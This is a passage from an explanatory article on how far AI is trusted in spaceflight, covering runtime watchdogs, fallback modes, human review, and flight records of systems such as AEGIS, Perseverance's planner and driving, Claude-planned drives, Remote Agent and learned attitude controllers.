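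The team also tested an "AI watchdog" called BetterNet on the flight data. BetterNet is a statistical model, not a watchdog timer, and estimates from the network's internal activity whether the network will meet its requirements. The network performance it predicted began to fall about 900 seconds into the test, which gave about 350 seconds of warning before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement.

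This result is promising, but the network missed the pointing requirement because it was correctly avoiding the Sun. The watchdog predicted a conflict between two requirements rather than a mistake by the network, and it did so in conditions similar to the simulations used to build it. One event cannot show how often the watchdog would miss a real error or raise a false alarm. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue in *GURU* that a model's own confidence cannot replace an independent check, because the model can be confidently wrong in new conditions. BetterNet is a separate model, but it depends on the network's internal activity and on simulation data, so it may fail in some of the same conditions as the network.

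The flight shows that a learned controller can work on real space hardware, as an earlier attitude controller did in *LeLaR* (2025), and it makes the simulations more credible. But it provides very little evidence about the failure rate. At 95% confidence, a single successful flight rules out only failure probabilities above 95%. Even if all eight hardware tests had gone perfectly, they would rule out only those above about 31%.

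The tests also left out the situations in which runtime assurance matters most. Hobbs and colleagues did not simulate broken sensors or wheels in the hardware tests, and they left the results for the satellite's safety guardrails, their term for runtime assurance, to a later paper. Pointing a small satellite also carries relatively little risk. A bad command may waste some power or interrupt communication for an hour, while a bad thrust command near another spacecraft can cause a collision.

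### Where safe mode does not work

A monitor needs a safe fallback, and which fallback is safe depends on the phase of the mission. During quiet periods in orbit, a satellite can enter safe mode and wait for help from the ground. During docking or landing, stopping can be the most dangerous choice.

| Phase | Possible fallback | Time to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise or quiet orbit | Safe mode | Hours or days |
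| Distant approach to another spacecraft | Drift into a safe orbit around it | Minutes or hours |
| Last metres before docking | Brake and back away | Seconds |
| Final descent to the Moon | Simpler landing guidance, or a climb back to orbit if fuel allows | Seconds |

A docking spacecraft that shuts off its thrusters keeps moving towards its target. Once the two are attached, even backing away can be dangerous, because a sudden burn may damage both. The 2021 tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommends a separate check that blocks the backup maneuver in such conditions.

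A lander has even fewer options. Hovering burns fuel, so with a 60-second reserve, its software has at most that long to look for another site before it must land. The backup must therefore be able to complete the landing, perhaps less accurately or with more fuel, and it needs nearly as much verification as if it were the main controller. This reduces the advantage of a simple backup, though engineers can still verify the backup by conventional methods.

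Limits can also conflict. If a lander can avoid a boulder only by using the fuel it needs to reach level ground, the filter will find no command that satisfies both limits. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which limit takes priority.

### When a person can decide

A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back. A lander descending at 50 metres per second falls 130 metres in that time, or 630 metres if the operator also takes ten seconds to decide. The round trip to Mars takes about 6 to 45 minutes, while a landing takes about seven. A 350-second warning like the watchdog's would be slightly too short to get an answer from Earth even when Mars is closest.

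A crew on board avoids the delay but still has to understand the problem quickly. In the F-16 incident, the instructor recognised the danger and called out three times, yet the student could not respond. A crew can be an extra safeguard during a slow docking, but designers should not count on a person to correct an error within a second or two.

Human approval is much more practical for decisions that can wait, such as next week's observation plan, a course correction or a software update. ECSS suggests letting a person veto an AI system's proposal if the risk is high or trust in the system is limited. For updates, it describes running a new network alongside the old one, but not in control, while developers compare their outputs. On Earth, according to Grosvenor and colleagues, an airspace management system that the FAA introduced in September 2026 leaves air traffic controllers responsible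 for keeping aircraft apart.

A human reviewer is also a monitor and has a miss rate. If one plan in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous ones, one dangerous plan in 10,000 gets through. A reviewer who approved every plan without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time, so a good record is weak evidence that a reviewer catches dangerous plans. Managers can measure the miss rate by secretly adding dangerous plans to those under review. A reviewer who catches all 30 of these plans probably misses fewer than one in ten, which is useful to know but far from the one in 10,000 in the monitor example.

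People can contribute more to fast decisions by setting limits beforehand. Mission controllers can spend weeks choosing a landing area, a minimum fuel reserve and a maximum speed at each altitude, and the onboard monitor can enforce those limits many times a second. The monitor would not catch a mistake in the limits themselves, so they need as careful a review as the software.

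## What has AI been trusted to do in space, and how well has it done it?

Space agencies have used AI mostly where a mistake would do little harm, or where simpler software or a person can catch it in time. Much of this AI uses hand-written rules, rather than machine learning, to search through possible schedules or compare images, so engineers can check it much as they check other flight software. The table orders the main examples roughly by how much harm an uncorrected error could do.

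| System | Task | Learned? | Possible cost of an uncorrected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite image filters | Delete useless pictures | Yes | A good picture |
| AEGIS | Choose rocks for a rover's laser | No | A few minutes of work |
| Perseverance's planner | Schedule the rover's day | No | Lost work or a drained battery |
| Perseverance's self-driving | Steer around hazards | No | A stuck or damaged rover |
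| Claude's route plans | Choose points along a drive | Yes | A stuck or damaged rover |
| Astrobee's learned controller | Fly a small robot inside the space station | Yes | A collision near the crew |
| Würzburg's attitude controller | Turn a satellite | Yes | Usually the satellite, though this one can tumble safely |
| Remote Agent | Run a space probe | No | The probe |
| Terrain-relative navigation | Guide a Mars landing | No | The rover, within seconds |

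### Choosing pictures and rocks

Many satellites take more pictures than they can send to Earth, and clouds spoil a large share of them. In 2020, ESA's Φ-Sat-1 became the first satellite to run a deep neural network on a dedicated AI chip, according to *AI actually flying on spacecraft today is a narrow fix* (Brown, 2026). The network found cloudy pictures so that the satellite could discard them. For another ESA satellite, OPS-SAT, one engineer built a similar filter for black, blurred and overexposed pictures in under two weeks.

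An onboard cloud filter can be useful even if it makes many mistakes. Suppose a satellite takes 300 pictures a day, 200 of them cloudy, and can send only 100. If it sends 100 at random, about 33 will be clear. A filter that judges 90% of each kind correctly keeps 90 clear pictures and 20 cloudy ones, so about 82 of the 100 it sends will be clear. It deletes ten clear pictures, but the operator still receives more than twice as many clear ones as before. The operator can measure the error rate by asking for a random sample of the rejected pictures.

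After a Mars rover drives, hours can pass before scientists see its new surroundings, and until then they cannot aim its laser at a particular rock. JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the rovers, developed the AEGIS software to aim the laser without waiting for them. AEGIS takes a picture, finds the outlines of rocks from changes in brightness, and measures features such as size, shape and distance. It then ranks the rocks against a profile scientists have chosen and points the laser at the best match.

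*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) covers the early use of AEGIS, the software that selects targets for the ChemCam instrument on the Curiosity rover. Over the last 2.5 kilometres of driving into unexplored terrain, AEGIS chose the material scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with about 24% expected without it. Articles often describe this result as 93% accuracy.

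JPL reports a lower rate for the first four years, more than 86%, compared with less than 20% for blind aiming. Brown, however, applies the 93% to all four years. Part of the drop from 93% may be due to chance, because AEGIS directed the laser only 54 times in its first year, according to JPL's *Laser-Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science*. Either rate is good enough for this job. After Curiosity's team began to use AEGIS, the laser's average rate rose 22%, from 255 to 311 shots per Martian day.

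Before the instrument moves, AEGIS rejects any target that would require pointing it too close to the Sun or at the rover. By May 2026, AEGIS had selected 293 targets for Perseverance, and none of its actions had triggered the rover's safety protections. By the rule of three, it might trigger them on up to 1% of targets. That rate would be unacceptable in a landing system, but a rover that interrupts an observation can usually try again.

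A poor choice of rock can do more harm if scientists base a decision on it. In one case, AEGIS's measurements showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the Perseverance team was looking for, and the team drove on without taking a sample. If the software had picked an atypical rock, the team might have left a good site.

### Scheduling a rover's day

Rover operators traditionally send a fixed list of instructions for the day. They cannot predict exactly how much time and energy each activity will need, so they must leave a margin, and the rover wastes whatever it does not use. Perseverance's onboard planner reduces this waste by changing the schedule on the spot, as Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) explain in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*.

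The planner took over in October 2023. It is a search program, not a neural network, and looks for a schedule that fits the available time and energy. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had run more than 400 plans over more than 700 Martian days. It revised the schedule 16 times a day on average and carried out over 12,000 activities. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) cites research that found the planner has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%.

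Scientists and engineers still request the activities, which limits what the planner can do wrong. A bad schedule could leave an observation unfinished or, at worst, drain the battery. Chien describes safety work from the planner's design through analysis, prototypes and tests. JPL then introduced the planner in stages while training the operators.

A 10% gain is large, but it does not justify much risk to the rover. If the planner could destroy Perseverance only on its first day, average science output would still rise as long as the chance of that was below 9%. But NASA would be very unlikely to accept a risk close to 9% with a rover that cost billions of dollars and has no replacement.

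### Driving on Mars

Perseverance's self-driving software builds a map of the ground from pairs of camera images and looks for a path the rover can cross safely. Its rules are hand-written. By 28 October 2024, the rover had completed about 90% of its travels autonomously, compared with about 6.2% for Curiosity, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). The share is 75%, or 22.3 of the first 29.8 kilometres, by a stricter count that includes only driving where the rover could steer around hazards by itself.

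By October 2026, Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres, farther than any other vehicle on another world (Gough, 2026, *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*). Its software can steer the rover or stop it. *AI for Science* (Mercer, 2026) shows a 2021 drive that ended automatically in front of a rock and a 2023 drive on which the rover found a way around hazards. A slow vehicle on firm ground can usually stop safely and wait for instructions.

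A driving mistake can still end a mission. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* lists sliding, tipping and getting stuck among the dangers, and notes that the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. The 22.3 kilometres of self-steered driving without such a loss are encouraging but statistically weak evidence, because by the rule of three they rule out only loss rates above one per 7.4 kilometres. Confidence in the software therefore has to come mainly from its design, tests on Earth and the rover's ability to stop.

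JPL also let an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, plan two drives for the Perseverance rover on 8 and 10 December 2025. Human planners normally choose the waypoints the rover follows, but the model chose them for these drives, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude used orbital images and elevation data, and the rover's own navigation handled the driving. The two drives covered 456 metres, as Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* reports.

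Engineers checked the plans before sending any commands. They ran the drives through a virtual copy of the rover, which tracked more than 500,000 variables. They also compared the route with ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen. The pictures showed sand ripples beside a narrow passage more clearly, so the engineers divided that part of the route into shorter segments.

Claude's role was therefore close to that of AI agents doing freelance work, whose clients can reject a bad result before using it. The two successful drives show that Claude can draft a usable route, but not how often it would send an unsupervised rover into sand. Two successes rule out only failure probabilities above 78%, and the drives tested Claude together with its reviewers and the rover's navigation.

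### Remote Agent and its deadlock

NASA gave AI much broader control in May 1999, when Remote Agent ran the Deep Space 1 probe for parts of a week. It used one program to make plans, another to carry them out and a third to diagnose faults. People had written its rules and models by hand. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) note in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer* that the planner scheduled observations and turns, while conventional control software carried out the turns.

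On the second day, Remote Agent failed to switch off the probe's ion engine on time. Two of its tasks had stopped because each was waiting for the other, a fault known as a deadlock. It arose in roughly this way:

1. The first task checked whether a certain event had happened and found that it had not.
2. Before the first task began to wait, the second task announced the event.
3. The first task missed the announcement and waited for it indefinitely.
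4. The second task then needed a response from the first and waited too.

The fault occurred only when steps happened in an unlucky order within a very short time, so ground tests had not revealed it. If such a coincidence happens once in 1,000 hours, a 100-hour test has a 90% chance of missing it. Two years earlier, NASA had used model checking to find the same kind of error in another part of the program.

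Controllers noticed the problem, stopped the experiment and returned the probe to its conventional software. Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives in a second run a few days later. The deadlock did little harm because the engine was producing little thrust in open space and controllers had time to act. The same fault during a landing would probably have destroyed the spacecraft.

### Learned controllers in flight

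The University of Würzburg's LeLaR project used a neural network to control a satellite's attitude for the first time. The satellite, InnoCube, weighs 4.2 kilograms and turns by changing the speed of three internal wheels. The researchers trained the network entirely in simulation, by reinforcement learning, and first tested it in orbit on 30 October 2025.

In later tests, the network and InnoCube's conventional controller had to bring the satellite within 1 degree of its target on every axis and keep it there for at least 15 seconds.

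| Test | Neural network | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|
| The same set of turns | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Varied turns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The comparison doesn't show that learned controllers are better. *LeLaR* points out that the conventional controller's designers had not aimed for high accuracy, because the satellite's strictest original requirement was 17 degrees. With a limit of 2 degrees, the conventional controller would have passed every test. The satellite also measured its movements with gyroscopes alone, so their errors affect the results for both controllers.

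In orbit, some wheels did not respond for up to 20 seconds after they started, a delay the researchers had not modelled. A turn that took 36 to 38 seconds in simulation took 44 to 96 seconds in flight. The network still reached its targets, which suggests it can cope with some unexpected conditions. But 13 successes in a row are still consistent with a failure probability as high as about 21%.

A safety cage based on the ECSS handbook limited the speed of the wheels and would have switched off the network if the satellite had turned faster than 20 degrees per second. No experiment could last longer than 15 minutes. The cage never had to intervene, so the flight did not test whether it would work in an emergency. A failure would have done little harm, because InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides and collects enough power even while tumbling.

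A learned controller failed aboard the International Space Station, and its safeguard worked. On 27 May 2025, Chapin and colleagues used the controller to fly Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that moves with electric fans. The robot attempted eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. During the first docking attempt, its position error exceeded a preset limit, so the software automatically switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded.

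Chapin and colleagues suspect that the robot misjudged its position, but they could not determine the cause. The fallback did not require a diagnosis because it responded to the size of the error. It relied on a controller that could hold the robot in place, which is a safe response for a robot floating slowly through a room.

### Guiding a Mars landing

Perseverance's landing on 18 February 2021 depended on automatic decisions that nobody on Earth could correct. Its terrain-relative navigation matched landmarks in pictures from a descent camera to those on a map made from orbital images, then combined the matches with measurements of the spacecraft's motion to calculate the rover's position. The landing software then used a stored hazard map to choose the safest spot within reach and steered towards it.

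Engineers wrote this system's matching method rather than training it from data, and people prepared the hazard map before the landing. The software could also check its matches, because correctly identified landmarks must all give the same position, while a false match usually disagrees with the rest. A network that assesses unfamiliar boulders from a single picture has no comparable check.

The engineers had tested the system on helicopter flights over desert, and the rover landed safely. A wrong position estimate could have steered it onto dangerous ground with no time to recover. The method depends on an accurate map and cannot avoid a boulder too small to appear in the orbital images. NASA let software make a decision on which the whole mission depended, but used a method that engineers could analyse step by step.

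### How much of the research has flown?

Researchers have proposed reinforcement learning for landing, docking and avoiding debris, as well as for turning satellites. In their November 2026 review, Lu and colleagues sorted 203 papers on such uses by type of test. If a paper reported several types, they counted only the one that ranked highest in a fixed order, with tests in orbit at the top.

| Main form of testing | Papers |
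|---|---|
| In orbit | 3 |
| Physical test rig on the ground | 4 |
| Spacecraft hardware connected to a simulation | 5 |
| Flight processor or flight software | 2 |
| Simulation with random variations or unfamiliar conditions | 52 |
| Detailed simulation | 6 |
| Simple or unspecified simulation, and other cases | 131 |

About 93% of the papers are in the simulation groups, 5% reached hardware or flight software on the ground, and 1.5% reached orbit. The three papers from orbit describe only two flights, because two cover the Astrobee test and the third covers InnoCube. The satellite test that Hobbs and colleagues reported in October 2026 adds a third flight.

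Classing a study as a hardware test can still overstate what its network did. In one experiment, eight floating platforms followed paths the researchers had calculated in advance, so the learned controller never steered them in real time. Another team prepared a learned controller for the OPS-SAT satellite but tested only the surrounding software in orbit.

With so few flights, published results provide little evidence of how learned controllers behave with real sensors, worn parts and unexpected faults. The small number does not prove that space agencies are blocking learned systems, because simulation is inexpensive and many of these papers compare algorithms that nobody intended to fly soon. The count also leaves out other kinds of machine learning, such as the cloud filter on Φ-Sat-1.

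### Sensible caution or a closed circle?

None of the AI mistakes described above destroyed a spacecraft. Supporters of caution can credit the operators, who gave AI jobs in which mistakes would do little damage, kept conventional software ready to take over, and were able to learn from Remote Agent's deadlock and Astrobee's failed docking. Chapin and colleagues, who want more autonomy in space, accept much of this argument. They note that spacecraft are among the most expensive things engineers build, and that learned controllers do not yet allow the same mathematical analysis as conventional ones.

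This record may look good only because operators have tried so little. The "trust gap" that Hobbs and colleagues describe reinforces itself, and it may keep learned systems off important missions no matter how well they would work. Caution also takes time and money. According to Chapin and colleagues, a specialist may need hours or days to prepare and check one robotic operation on a satellite-servicing spacecraft.

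Judging by past missions, new systems can get out of this circle, but slowly. AEGIS first ran in 2010 on the Opportunity rover, which had landed six years earlier for a mission of 90 Martian days. It reached Curiosity after that rover's main mission and Perseverance in 2022. Planning software took 24 years to get from Deep Space 1 to routine use on Perseverance. Old rovers and experimental probes are good places to try new systems first, because their operators lose less if the software fails.

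Small satellites could speed up this testing. InnoCube completed seven turns in one 15-minute session. At one session a day, it would need about 32 years to complete the 81,000 failure-free trials that would support the capsule example's limit of 1 failure in 27,000. A hundred such satellites could finish in four months. The trials would have to cover varied conditions, and a single failure would lengthen the test.

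The disagreement is therefore largely about how strongly success on cheap spacecraft supports using AI on expensive ones. That success is strong evidence if the next satellite has similar wheels, sensors and tasks, but much weaker evidence if the next job is a landing, where the dangers are different and there is no time to recover. More flights of small satellites would help in the first case, but a landing also requires better ways to verify a learned system before it flies.

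Researchers are looking for such methods. In October 2026, the Keck Institute for Space Studies at Caltech held a course on the subject, *Too Distant, Too Uncertain, Too Unforgiving*. Its programme included the limits of current verification methods and the difficulty of assuring more intelligent systems. The accompanying symposium aimed to begin work on a new approach to assurance.

### Would researchers let AI control a crewed vehicle?

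Few of these researchers propose giving a learned system sole control of a crewed vehicle today. Tremper (2026) concludes in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space* that AI is not yet intelligent enough to keep human travellers safe by itself. Chapin and colleagues call for more research into safety guarantees that others can verify. The Würzburg team presents its network as an addition to established control methods, not a replacement. NASA still advises against using AI in safety-critical roles without an approved safety case.

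Developers of other vehicles are more willing to rely on learned systems. At the Caltech course, Eric Wolff of General Motors was scheduled to explain how the company uses foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, as a basis for its self-driving cars. These cars are also meant to carry people, but a car company can collect far more evidence than the operator of a crewed spacecraft, and its cars can often pull over when something goes wrong.

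The case for more onboard autonomy gets stronger as crews travel farther from Earth and wait longer for help. Near Mars, software that diagnoses a fault and suggests a repair could be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, as long as the astronauts have time to check its advice.
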